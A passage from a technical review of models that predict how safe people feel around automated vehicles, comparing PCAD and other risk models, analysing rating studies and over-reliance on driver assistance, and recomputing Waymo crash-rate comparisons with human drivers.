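The result is in joules, so it still has to be converted into a rating. He and colleagues rescaled each model's outputs linearly so that the lowest in the dataset became 0 and the highest became 10. A converted score of 7 therefore shows where an event lies within one dataset, not how a passenger would rate it on its own.

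### Potential collision avoidance difficulty

PCAD starts from a different theory, in which people's sense of risk comes from difficulty in the driving task rather than from estimating probabilities. It measures difficulty as the smallest change of velocity that would take the car off a collision course.

The model first calculates the safe set V, the velocities that avoid a collision. Pilots and sailors know that another craft is on a collision course if it stays in the same direction from them and keeps getting closer. Cars are too large to treat as points, so PCAD draws lines from the front corners of the driver's car to the rear corners of the vehicle ahead. The vehicles will pass each other if all the lines are turning the same way, and will collide if some are turning left and others right while the distance shrinks.

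The perceived risk is then

R = ‖v_g‖ × W

where v_g is the shortest change from the car's velocity to the safe set, and W is a weight for the consequences of a crash.

Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s, 12 m behind a leader at 22 m/s, and both cars are 1.8 m wide. Slowing down would require a change of 8 m/s. Moving sideways just fast enough to miss the leader requires much less:

‖v_g‖ = Δv × w / √(d² + w²) = 8 × 1.8 / √(12² + 1.8²) = 1.2 m/s

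where Δv is the closing speed, w the cars' width and d the gap. The model takes the smaller figure, so in simple car-following it always chooses to steer. On a motorway with a lorry alongside, that choice may not exist. He and colleagues acknowledge that drivers weigh braking and steering differently and that the model does not.

At equal speeds v_g would be zero, and PCAD would have the same blind spot for tailgating as TTC. It avoids this by using perceived velocities in place of actual ones:

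v′ = v + a × t_a + Δv_u

Here a is the vehicle's acceleration and t_a is how far ahead the driver anticipates its effect. The term Δv_u allows for uncertainty in each vehicle's velocity. It is directed towards the other vehicle, because possible movement away does not add to perceived risk. If the driver allows for the leader being 4 m/s slower than it is and their own car being 1 m/s faster, the imagined closing speed is 5 m/s and v_g becomes 0.7 m/s. In the preprint of the paper, He and colleagues also tested PCAD without the uncertainty term. The share of variation in the average ratings that it explained fell from 90% to 58% for merging and from 90% to 81% for obstacles.

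The weight is

W = β × (v_s / v_ref)^α

where v_s is the car's own speed, v_ref is a reference such as the speed limit, α sets how strongly speed matters, and β is the same mass ratio as before. The mass ratio would make a lorry almost twice as frightening as a car. But He and colleagues set β to 1 in their tests, because neither dataset included vehicles of different mass. The data could not settle the effect of speed either. Changing α from 0 to 2.5 on the merging data moved the explained variation only between 80% and 90%, since the car's speed hardly varied.

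The effect of acceleration is also less certain than it appears from the formula. The best fit to the merging data gave an anticipation time of 0.01 s for the other vehicle, so if that vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², its perceived speed falls by only 0.08 m/s. In the fitted model, a braking vehicle raises perceived risk almost entirely through the speed it has already lost.

### How the four models compared

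He and colleagues tested the models on two datasets. The merging data contain 414 ratings from the simulator study used to develop the regression. The obstacle data contain 2,496 ratings from the experiment used to develop the driving risk field. In that experiment, people drove manually at 25 m/s and a stationary obstacle suddenly appeared at one of 77 positions ahead.

In the table, the error is the root mean square difference between predicted and actual ratings on a scale of 0 to 10. The explained variation is for ratings averaged over everyone who saw the same type of event. The transfer error is the error of a model fitted to one dataset and applied to the other.

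| | Regression | Driving risk field | Probabilistic field | PCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Merging** | | | | |
| Error | 2.18 | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.25 |
| Explained variation | 90% | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time per step | 0.0002 ms | 1.3 ms | 6.1 ms | 2.8 ms |
| Transfer error | 7.72 | 5.14 | 4.86 | 2.37 |
| **Obstacles** | | | | |
| Error | 3.20 | 2.17 | 3.34 | 2.27 |
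| Explained variation | 38% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Detection rate | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time per step | 0.0002 ms | 1.2 ms | 0.01 ms | 6.7 ms |
| Transfer error | 3.20 | 3.19 | 3.48 | 2.28 |

The regression and the driving risk field each had the smallest error on the data they were derived from. PCAD's error was a close second on both datasets, and its main advantage is that its error hardly rose in transfer. The driving risk field transferred badly, partly because its look-ahead time is not a stable human trait. The best value was 1.2 s for merging and 8.1 s for obstacles, compared with 3 s on the Nissan track.

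When transferred to merging, the regression still ranked the event types in nearly the right order and explained 88% of the variation between them. However, the overall level of its ratings was wrong, with an error of 7.7 points.

Even the best models have errors of more than 2 points on a scale of 10, which is large. They can still explain 90% of the variation because they predict averages well and individuals badly. An assessor can use them to estimate how a group would rank a set of events, but not how frightened a particular passenger would be.

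The detection rate is of very little use to an assessor because He et al. count an event as detected if the model returns any nonzero value. The probabilistic field has a floor of 0.001, so it counts as detecting every event, and the bell curve in the driving risk field never reaches zero either. Only the regression could fail to detect an event, and it did so because most of the obstacles were not directly ahead.

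The computing times came from a laptop processor. At 6.7 ms per step, PCAD would need just under four hours to score 10,000 scenes of 20 seconds at ten steps per second. That is fast enough for offline use, but PCAD could be too slow inside a vehicle if it had to assess several neighbouring vehicles at once.

It is also unclear what the obstacle data measure. He and colleagues call the numbers ratings of perceived risk, but they also write that people in the original experiment rated the steering effort required. PCAD calculates the effort required to avoid a collision, so it may fit those ratings better than it would predict fear. Its success also doesn't prove that people feel the difficulty of avoiding a collision rather than the probability of one, because the regression explained the merging averages just as well without including either.

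### Models that learn from ratings

A neural network can fit ratings more closely than any of these formulas. In their 2025 motorway study, He and colleagues trained one on three quarters of their 105 simulated events and tested it on the remaining quarter, rotating the test quarter until they had covered every event. They also refitted PCAD and the driving risk field on the same training events. The mean error was 0.51 points for the network, 1.62 for PCAD and 2.12 for the driving risk field.

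These errors are smaller than those in the table mainly because the target was an average curve for each event, not thousands of individual ratings. The comparison also favours the network because the target curves have an assumed shape, with a quick rise and a slow fade, which a network can learn. PCAD and the driving risk field respond only to the present moment and tend to produce abrupt spikes.

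The assumed shape is also weak because it came from the pressure sensor in the 25-person simulator study. In the PCAD paper, He and colleagues compared their model with the sensor's continuous signals and reported its errors at the peaks. They left out the timing results because they had noticed that participants pressed in a fixed pattern whatever the actual risk at that moment, and concluded that the signals held no reliable information about timing. Some of the network's accuracy may therefore reflect how people press a sensor.

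The network was less accurate on types of event it had never seen. Adding ten events of the new type cut the median error by 41% for a car that merges and brakes, by 25% for a neighbouring vehicle that drifts sideways, and by 8% to 11% for the other two types. An assessor who applies a model to a new type of event should therefore plan to collect ratings for at least ten such events.

Huang, Yang and Hu (2025), in *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, trained a neural network on real-time risk ratings from 20 people in a simulator. It predicted the ratings with 88% accuracy and was more accurate than three earlier risk models. A semi-supervised method, in which the model supplies some of the training labels, raised accuracy by 20%. This method smooths out random variation in what people report, but people differ in what frightens them, so it may also remove real disagreement.

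### Several neighbours at once

He and colleagues tested PCAD with only one other vehicle at a time. They suggest extending it by finding the velocities that are safe with respect to every nearby road user. This would capture combined dangers that adding up the risk from each one misses, such as a pedestrian ahead and a lorry close behind. None of the studies described here compared the extended version with people's risk ratings.

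The multi-vehicle framework by Del Re and colleagues combines existing surrogate measures instead. For each neighbour, it applies its scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 separately to post-encroachment time (PET), inverse TTC and the required deceleration. The total risk is

R = Σ w_pos × (w_1 × PET score + w_2 × deceleration score + w_3 × inverse TTC score)

where w_1 to w_3 weight the measures and w_pos weights the neighbour's position. The positions are ahead, behind, and alongside but drifting into the lane in front of or behind the car. In one recording, an overtaking car strayed slightly towards the lane, giving a PET of 0.43 s. That scores 0.5, and with a weight of one third and the other measures at zero, the total is about 0.17.

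A second version replaces the scores with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce the measures seen in safe driving. The worse it reproduces the measures from a new situation, the higher the framework's risk estimate.

Del Re and colleagues wanted their calculated risk to match how safe drivers feel, but their data contained no ratings. They used drone recordings of 70,040 vehicles that stayed in their lanes on German motorways, and took jerk as a sign of the driver's reaction. For each vehicle, they compared the size of the changes in calculated risk with that of the jerk. They allowed the driver up to two seconds to react, chose the delay that gave the strongest match, and then calculated a rank correlation.

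The abstract calls the performance outstanding, while the conclusion calls the correlations moderate. Even "moderate" overstates them, because the averages include only the vehicles whose correlation was statistically significant. The next table compares the number of significant and non-significant results.

| Neighbours included | Scores with equal weights | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and behind | 0.09 | 0.31 |
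| All, equally weighted | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| All, with double weight for those alongside | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Even in the best case, fewer than a third of vehicles showed a significant relationship, and leaving out the rest inflates the average correlation. If calculated risk and jerk were unrelated and each recording contained 50 independent moments, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.28 to count as significant. The significant positive correlations would therefore average more than 0.28 by chance alone. Choosing the best delay for each vehicle produces more of these chance correlations.

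The abstract's claim that including all surrounding vehicles significantly improved performance holds for the scores, where the ratio rose from 0.09 to 0.25, but not for the autoencoder, where it fell from 0.31 to 0.18. The best results came from the autoencoder with only the vehicles ahead and behind. Doubling the weight of vehicles alongside did not improve the results, so the study gives little guidance on how much each position matters to drivers.

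Jerk is a poor measure of how safe people feel. Drivers also speed up and slow down for exits, speed limits and hills. A frightened driver may hold the pedal still, and passengers don't control the car's speed. Braking also changes the gap and closing speed to the cars ahead and behind, so jerk can cause a change in calculated risk as well as result from one. In the one longer recording examined, the driver did not respond when a car strayed towards the lane near the beginning. A similar incident near the end had a correlation of 0.34 at a delay of 0.25 s, which is very fast for a human reaction and may mean that the driver had seen the other car coming.

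The framework is a reasonable way to calculate objective risk from several neighbouring vehicles. No one has yet tested whether it predicts how safe people feel. That test would require ratings from drivers or passengers in the same scenes.

### City streets

Most of these results come from motorways, simulators or a test track. City traffic adds pedestrians, cyclists, blocked views and right-of-way rules. None of the four models includes a traffic light or a zebra crossing. The Nissan track had a zebra crossing, but the drivers were told to ignore it.

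Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, adapt the driving risk field to urban junctions. They make the field's reach depend on speed in a way that suits slow traffic, and set the field to zero beyond that reach. They multiply it by a cost that rises with the other road user's speed and with the relative speed, which the original field left out. Calculating this for every moment of a large recording is slow, so they train a neural network to predict the result from a short stretch of motion.

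They trained the network on recordings of junctions, roundabouts and merges in several countries and tested it on a separate set from busy junctions with traffic lights, where about a quarter of vehicles were involved in potential conflicts. The network scored a randomly chosen risky scene higher than a harmless one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which makes it useful for choosing scenes to test. But it learned from a formula, and the test labels marked hazardous events rather than people's fear, so the result is evidence about measured risk. The word "perceived" in the title refers to the formula's origin.

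*Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (2025) comes closer to what an assessor needs. It uses videos of real driving from the nuPlan dataset to predict perceived risk from the vehicle's motion, its surroundings and the driver's personal characteristics. Including personal characteristics improved the predictions, which is consistent with the four general models' large errors for individuals.

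Vehicle motion alone may not be enough to predict the risk perceived by people outside the vehicle. In the virtual-reality experiment of *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*, pedestrians rated the risk in the second lane 1.0 points higher when the automated vehicles were trucks instead of cars, and 0.4 points higher in rain. Ratings also differed by 0.8 points depending on how the vehicle in the far lane responded to them. None of the four models includes the weather or a vehicle's readiness to yield.

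### Using a model in an assessment

The safest use of a model that predicts perceived risk is to choose which scenes people should rate. Suppose the model has scored 10,000 simulated scenes. The assessor could ask people to rate the 100 highest-scoring scenes and 100 drawn at random from the other 9,900. If people found three of the random scenes as frightening as the top ones, there would probably be about 300 such scenes among the 9,900, and the assessor would need a better model or more ratings.

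An assessor can also use a model to compare two versions of the driving software in the same scenes, since some of the model's errors will affect both versions equally. This works only if the developer has not used the same model to design the vehicle. If the developer built PCAD into the planning software as a quantity to minimise, as He and colleagues suggest, the vehicle would score well on PCAD whether or not its passengers felt safer. The assessor would then have to rely on ratings or on a model the developer had not used.

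For motorway merging and braking, the regression is a good baseline, and a more complex model should replace it only if it predicts perceived risk more accurately for events that weren't used to fit either model. PCAD is the better choice when vehicles approach from the side or when the new scenes differ from those used to fit it. The driving risk field suits bends and roadside objects. In each case, the assessor should refit the model to ratings from the intended users, because people supervising a Level 2 car or steering round an obstacle have a task that passengers in a Level 4 vehicle do not.

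None of these models can yet predict an absolute level of perceived safety for a deployment decision or replace the judgments of pedestrians and cyclists, so assessors still have to ask people how safe they feel.

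## Why the two measures disagree in traffic

When people's ratings differ from a surrogate measure for the same moment, the cause may be the measure, how the vehicle drives, or what people know about the vehicle. Each cause needs a different remedy, so an assessor has to identify the cause before changing anything.

### The gaps drivers choose when changing lanes

Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal examined 1,546 lane changes in drone recordings of German motorways. In each case, one car had just overtaken another with no other traffic close by. In 832 cases, the overtaken driver moved left, behind the faster car. In the other 714, the overtaking driver moved right, ahead of the slower car.

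The study infers how safe these drivers felt from their lane changes, without asking them. It assumes that people change lanes only when they judge it safe, so it treats the gap at the moment a car crosses the lane marking as one its driver accepts.

| Mean at the start of the lane change | Moving in behind a faster car | Moving in ahead of a slower car |
|---|---|---|
| Headway | 0.375 s | 0.616 s |
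| Gap | 10.7 m | 17.3 m |
| Speed difference | 5.1 m/s | 6.4 m/s |
| PICUD, 1 s reaction | 30.8 m | 50.3 m |

Both headways are well below the usual 1 s threshold, but PICUD shows a comfortable margin in both cases because the car in front is faster and the gap is growing. At constant speeds, the headway behind the faster car would reach 1 s after about 3.6 s. When a short headway occurs with a growing gap and a positive PICUD, the assessor should question the choice of measure before blaming the drivers' judgement.

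Drivers also left about 60% more room when the other car would end up behind them. Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal conclude that what feels safe depends on a driver's position, but they don't explain why. One plausible reason is that a driver who moves in behind another car can brake if something goes wrong, while one who moves in ahead depends on the driver behind. The 20 m difference in PICUD overstates this preference, because only 6.5 m of it comes from the longer gap and the rest comes from the larger speed difference.

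A second comparison gave mixed results. In 316 cases, a car moved into a gap between a faster leader and a slower follower. The headway behind it was on average 3.7 times the headway in front, which agrees with the first result. Measured by PICUD, however, the margin was larger towards the leader than towards the follower. The average ratio is also a poor summary, because ratios of 4 and ¼ are equal imbalances in opposite directions, yet they average 2.1. Most of these cars moved left, so the direction of the lane change may have mattered.

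The main weakness is that an accepted gap is not the smallest gap that would have felt safe. Someone who has finished overtaking may be in no hurry to move back, while someone waiting to pull out may go at the first opportunity. Mirrors may also have an influence, but people misjudge distances in convex mirrors by less than the difference found here. These mirrors also make cars look further away, which should lead drivers to leave less room in front of the car behind, not more.

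### Safe driving that feels dangerous

People may feel unsafe because they have lost control, even if the vehicle's path is safe. George and colleagues compared shared steering, in which the driver and the system act on the wheel together, with traded steering, in which control passes between them. Participants reported a greater sense of control with shared steering. But in both modes, some felt the system was taking control away when the wheel pushed against the way they intended to steer. The system in this experiment also steered towards a motorcycle, so some of their unease was justified.

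Being able to intervene can itself make people feel safe. One Tesla driver quoted in *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) said, "I feel safe because I can take over at any time." If someone rates the ride as less safe when the system resists or overrides them, but gaps and closing speeds stay the same, loss of control is a likely cause. An assessor can test this by repeating the ride with and without a working stop button.

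A second cause is that the vehicle can react faster than its passengers expect. In the example of two cars 12 m apart, an automated follower with a 0.2 s reaction time stops safely where a driver who needs 1 s would crash. A passenger who judges by their own reaction time would find any headway between 0.2 and 1 s too short, which is a gap of 6 to 30 m at 30 m/s.

There is some indirect evidence that passengers judge an automated vehicle as if a person were driving. The simulator study *Risk Assessment by a Passenger of an Autonomous Vehicle Among Pedestrians* found that passengers' perceived risk depended on both the time to collision when the vehicle began to avoid a pedestrian and how much room it left. A vehicle that reacts quickly can begin later and still pass safely, but the late start may worry passengers. To check for this cause, the assessor can calculate PICUD once with the vehicle's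 reaction time and once with 1 s, to represent a human driver. If the ratings follow the second version more closely, passengers are probably judging the vehicle by human reaction times. The assessor should also confirm that the vehicle reacts and brakes as well as assumed, because if it doesn't, the passengers' worry may be justified.

Unclear intentions can have a similar effect. In the merging experiment, one driver complained of the automated car's "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour". But explaining more does not always help. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker cite a study of partial automation in which explanations of the system's behaviour produced the lowest trust, while a display with transparent information produced higher trust. They also cite a robot study in which unpredictable behaviour did not affect perceived safety, but transparency about the robot's reasons improved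 it.

To test whether people feel unsafe because the vehicle is hard to predict, the assessor can pause a recording just before the vehicle acts and ask them what it will do next. If those who guess wrong also feel less safe, unpredictability is probably part of the problem. Another sign is that the vehicle repeatedly switches between accelerating and braking before it starts a manoeuvre.

Abrupt braking can increase the margin to the road user ahead while frightening the people on board. *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport* describes robot buses that braked suddenly whenever their sensors detected any traffic risk. Such braking could make passengers feel less safe, and their fear could reflect a real danger that a collision measure leaves out, because standing passengers could fall. A drop in safety ratings at peaks of deceleration, especially when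 no other road user is near, is a sign that braking explains the disagreement. The assessor should check for falls on board and for a following driver who might not stop in time.

### The label "automated"

Calling a vehicle automated may change how people judge it, even if it drives the same way as before. Meda, Ilic and colleagues appear to have found a very large effect in *A Simulator Study on Car User's Perceptions in Interaction with Autonomous Shuttles*. Participants drove a simulated car along a 1.6 km route on a university campus near Munich, first with a conventional shuttle in the traffic and then with one the experimenters described as autonomous. Among the 22 people included in the analysis, mean perceived safety on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.9 with the conventional shuttle and 2.8 with the autonomous one.

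Meda and colleagues state that the shuttles behaved identically and only the spoken description differed. The encounters may still have differed, because each participant's speed affected where and how closely they met the shuttle. The published results cover questionnaire answers and do not compare gaps or speeds. The autonomous shuttle also always came second, so practice, tiredness or guesses about the study's purpose could have affected the ratings.

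A more serious problem is that the table gives the same mean (2.818) and standard deviation (1.816) for perceived safety and for stress with the autonomous shuttle. This could be a coincidence, but the stress ratings may have replaced the safety ratings by mistake. Stress barely changed between the two drives, from 2.7 to 2.8, which would be odd if people had felt so much less safe. The reported significance test cannot rule out a copying error, since an error in the data would have affected the test too. The test also treated the two sets of ratings as coming from different people. An assessor should not rely on the three-point difference unless the original data confirm it.

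A field test with cyclists suggests that the label has a much smaller effect. In *Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist* (Oskina, Farah and colleagues, 2023), 25 people cycled along a closed street while a car followed or overtook them. A person always drove the car, but on some rides it carried a "self-driving" sticker and the researchers told the cyclist that it was automated. They varied the order of the rides between cyclists, who rated the risk from 0 to 100 after each ride.

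| Increase in perceived risk compared with riding alone | Described as automated | Described as manual |
|---|---|---|
| Car follows | 5.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Car overtakes | 5.9 points | 4.3 points |

The label therefore added about 2 points out of 100. The paper concludes that the label raised perceived risk during overtaking but not during following, although the estimated difference was slightly larger for following. Trust mattered more, as a one-point increase on the five-point trust scale was associated with a 6.7-point fall in perceived risk. When cyclists named what influenced their ratings, distance accounted for 31% of their answers and the driving mode for 15%.

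The paper also reports higher objective risk when the supposedly automated car overtook than when the manual one did. But only 80 of the 194 rides had usable movement data. Among these, 14 of the 20 "automated" overtakes were at the lower speed and 14 of the 20 manual ones were at the higher speed, so the difference may have come from speed rather than the label.

To detect a label effect, the assessor needs to show different people the same recording with different descriptions, or repeat a controlled manoeuvre under each description in varied order. If the ratings change while the motion stays the same, the label is the likely cause.

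### Dangerous driving that feels safe

A smooth ride shows passengers how well a vehicle handles ordinary traffic, but says little about rare failures. One driver interviewed by Nordhoff and Hagenzieker called Tesla's Autopilot "very safe" after 30,000 miles. Suppose a system made a dangerous error once every 100,000 miles on average. The probability of driving 30,000 miles without experiencing one would be

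e^(−30,000 / 100,000) = 0.74

About three quarters of drivers would therefore reach 30,000 miles without seeing the error, and their confidence could grow throughout.

Passenger ratings for a Level 4 service have the same weakness. Suppose 100,000 passengers each take one trip, and all of them rate it 9 out of 10 except one, who is in a serious crash and rates it 0. The crash lowers the average by only 0.00009 points. A high average rating is therefore not evidence that serious failures are rare enough.

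With partial automation, confidence can also lead drivers to stop supervising. Of the 103 users interviewed, 93% said they trusted Autopilot and none said they distrusted it. Three quarters agreed that it had no safety issues, but the question was worded as a statement to confirm, which may have encouraged agreement. Only 42% trusted FSD Beta, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system.

Of these participants, 79% correctly said Autopilot did not make driving autonomous, and 90% knew it required hands on the wheel. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker nevertheless found that a correct understanding did not guarantee proper use. One participant put hands on the wheel on the motorway only "to appease the system". The researchers recruited largely through social media groups, and 91% of participants were men, so the percentages may not apply to all owners.

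In a field trial reported in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation*, 29 people in three groups drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. In the second half of the trial, they were more likely to be distracted or to drive with both hands off the wheel when using the system than when driving manually. This behaviour had become more common in two of the groups. The third was distracted throughout, for more than 30% of the time spent using the system, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS. However, drivers may choose to use automation when the road is easy, so the comparison with manual driving does not show how much of the distraction the system caused.

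In another trial, 14 people with no experience of partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. According to Electronics360, they covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Around half of the warnings came while the driver had a hand on the wheel, so a warning does not always mean that the driver has stopped paying attention.

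Many drivers soon learned when the reminders would come. IIHS president David Harkey warned that people can learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". Yet in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, most users who had received reminders said the reminders made them feel safer. An assessor therefore has to measure whether reminders improve attention as well as whether people like them.

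The main sign of over-reliance is that perceived safety rises over several weeks while the system performs no better and drivers look away more or respond more slowly. Researchers can detect this by comparing the first and last weeks of a trial, or by staging a failure on a test track once drivers are used to the system. Another warning sign is that drivers' safety ratings stay equally high inside and outside the operational design domain.

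High confidence in automation can be justified. Some participants with visual or physical impairments felt safer using automation than driving manually. They were comparing the system with their own driving, so they could be right even if it was no safer than an average driver.

### Where the measures agree

Close overtaking of cyclists is both dangerous and frightening. Rasch, Moll and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' and cyclists' safety perceptions in overtaking maneuvers*, analysed 100 overtakes of eight cyclists on rural roads in Spain. The cyclists pressed a button to rate each overtake as it happened, and they perceived more risk when cars passed closer or faster. Closer and faster passes also increase the air forces that can make a cyclist wobble or fall.

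The fitted model shows how cyclists trade distance against speed. An extra metre of clearance changed the log-odds of a higher risk rating by −4.00, while each extra metre per second of speed changed them by +0.23. A car that passes 10 km/h faster would therefore need to leave about 0.16 m more room to feel equally safe:

0.23 × 2.78 / 4.00 = 0.16 m

On a Swedish test track, 18 drivers rated their discomfort while overtaking a robot cyclist. They felt more discomfort when a vehicle was oncoming, especially if it was close, but their clearance from the cyclist had no clear effect. Each group responded to the greatest danger to itself. The samples were small and the two groups did not rate the same overtakes, but the result is a good reason not to use passengers' ratings to judge how safely a vehicle passes cyclists.

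City data also support the link between distance and comfort. In *How motorized vehicles overtake*, 42.5% of 720 overtakes were closer than the legal minimum of 1.5 m. Cyclists felt at least fairly comfortable in 69% of situations, but close passes made them uncomfortable. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports that a third of 96 measured passes were closer than 5 feet (1.52 m). However, the sensor measured only vehicles within its range, which left out most of the 315 overtakes. If all the unmeasured vehicles were further away than 5 feet, about 10% of all overtakes were closer than that.

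This agreement applies to passes that people experience. In *Cars overtaking cyclists on different urban road types*, von Stülpnagel, Hologa and Riach showed people pictures of streets and found that their expectations of safe passing did not match the distances observed on those types of road. Ratings of pictures therefore cannot replace ratings of real encounters. People can also misjudge distances but still rank them sensibly. Online participants in a study by Sapienza and Bazilinskyy underestimated overtaking distances, particularly wide ones, but felt safer when the distance was greater.

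### When feeling is the better guide

People's feelings can be the better guide when they respond to a danger that the metric omits, such as poor visibility. Siebert and Wallis (2019) found that people preferred longer headways when they could not see as far. Headway does not account for visibility, although a driver in fog has less time to notice hazards. If an automated vehicle's sensors can detect hazards from further away than its passengers can, some of the passengers' fear may be unnecessary, but the assessor should check the sensors' range in fog before dismissing it.

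Duration is another reason the two measures disagree. In the cyclist field test, the objective risk stayed about the same while the car followed, but towards the end cyclists began to speed up and look over their shoulders, which caused some loss of balance and brought them closer to the kerb. The risk measure did not capture that being followed made them ride less safely. The cyclists rated each ride only once, so the study cannot show when they became uneasy. Oskina and colleagues recommend that the car follow cyclists over short distances and overtake them on longer ones.

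Feelings are a weaker guide to dangers that people cannot see, such as a software fault or a worn brake. People may also feel no difference between two safe options. In a doctoral thesis, Siebert found that headway affected how people felt only when it fell below a critical threshold. Increasing an already comfortable headway could therefore reduce measured risk without making anyone feel safer.

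An assessor can ask people what worried them and then check whether it could cause harm. If several people independently mention the same thing, and it predicts late braking, falls or near misses, the assessor should add it to the measure of risk.

### Choosing what to fix

An assessor could work through a disagreement as follows.

1. **Check the data.** Confirm that the ratings and the vehicle log refer to the same moment, and note whose safety each describes. Sirgabsou and colleagues describe the context of a psychological hazard by the state of the vehicle, the conditions outside it and the person's state of mind. Recording all three makes it easier to compare similar events.

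2. **Test the metric.** Recalculate it with different reaction times and braking rates, and include the vehicle behind. Look for omitted factors such as visibility, duration and falls on board. If a reasonable change brings the measured risk into line with the ratings and improves the prediction of actual harm, fix the metric. Matching the ratings alone is not enough, because the ratings may be wrong. If the new result shows an unacceptable risk, fix the driving too.

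3. **If measured risk is high but people feel safe, reduce the risk first.** Change the driving or restrict where the system can operate. If the danger comes from inattentive supervision, redesign the attention monitoring and test it over several weeks. Information can help, but the Tesla interviews show that drivers may understand the limits and still ignore them.

4. **If measured risk is low but people feel unsafe, vary the driving and the information separately.** The invented ratings below are averages on a scale of 0 to 10 for the same event.

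| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Present braking | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Smoother braking | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Smoother braking adds 2.5 points and an explanation adds only 0.5, so the developer should change how the vehicle drives. If the explanation had made most of the difference, better information would be the simpler remedy. That information has to be accurate, and it should not persuade pedestrians or supervising drivers to give up caution that protects them.

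5. **Keep safety fixed while adjusting comfort.** Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, adapted a vehicle's speed, acceleration and allowance for motion sickness to passengers' preferences, but kept the weight on collision risk constant. A separate safety check could override the planned movement. The emotion score improved in seven of nine scenarios and there were no collisions. The passengers were simulated, however, so the method still needs testing with real people. The safety check intervened in 1.6% of the frames recorded during learning, which suggests that the fixed weight was not enough by itself.

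6. **Measure both again.** Use new participants and include events that did not guide the change. Check the people outside the vehicle as well, since gentler braking for passengers may leave less room for a cyclist. Reject any change that makes people feel safer by raising the measured risk above the limit set at the start.

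## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Once a fleet has driven tens of millions of miles, an assessor can measure its crash rate directly and compare it with the human benchmark:

rate ratio = (fleet crashes / fleet miles) / (human crashes / human miles)

A ratio of 0.5 means the fleet crashes half as often per mile as human drivers. It is hard to make the two crash counts cover the same kinds of event, because robotaxi companies report scrapes that most drivers would never report to the police.

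The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The Waymo crash data came from reports to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while automation of Level 2 or above is engaged, or within 30 seconds afterwards. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact involving a Level 4 vehicle, including a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park.

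| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Federal records on Level 4 vehicles, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Merge duplicate reports and updates | 977 |
| Remove 239 incidents that were off public roads, happened under manual driving or were not really crashes, and two with no usable description | 736 |
| Keep those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Keep Waymo vehicles | 89 |
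| Keep those with no human driver in the vehicle | 64 |

The data on human drivers' crashes came from state databases of police reports, which leave out most crashes with only minor damage. The reporting threshold is usually $1,000 in damage, but $300 in Arizona, and many drivers don't report crashes above it. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that police received no report of more than half of US crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries.

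To make the two counts comparable, the researchers read each federal report and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They included every crash in which an airbag deployed, but usually excluded those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they reached agreement.

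The result depends heavily on which incidents are judged reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents. The researchers were confident that 25 of these were reportable and unsure about 39, and they counted both groups.

| Waymo crashes counted | Crashes per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable (64) | 1.28 | 68% lower |
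| Clearly reportable (25) | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row divides the raw federal crash count by Waymo's mileage, so it compares all Waymo crashes, however minor, with only police-reported human crashes.

The researchers also checked how often the federal reports mentioned police involvement, and found it in 68% of the clearly reportable crashes, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of those left out. They concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But the group left out is so large that its 16% comes to about 92 incidents, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and the rate was 59% lower than the human one instead of 68%. The 59% figure probably understates the difference, since police may get involved in a robotaxi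 crash that they would ignore between ordinary cars.

### Matching the roads and the miles

Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways in these years, so the researchers excluded motorway crashes and miles from the human data. Motorways had accounted for 22% of the human crash involvements. They usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would have made the human benchmark too low.

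The human benchmark must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. In the 2022 national figures Waymo uses as an example, 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If Teoh and colleagues had counted crashes, at about 1.8 vehicles per crash, their benchmark would have been about 2.3 and the ratio would have been 0.57.

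They counted vehicles correctly. Waymo had 64 crash involvements in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, and human drivers had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The ratio is 0.32. Nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, n, so a good approximation is

95% interval = ratio × e^(±1.96 / √n)

For 64 crashes, this formula gives an interval of 0.25 to 0.40, as in the study. The interval does not account for uncertainty about which crashes to count. The same formula gives the intervals for each city.

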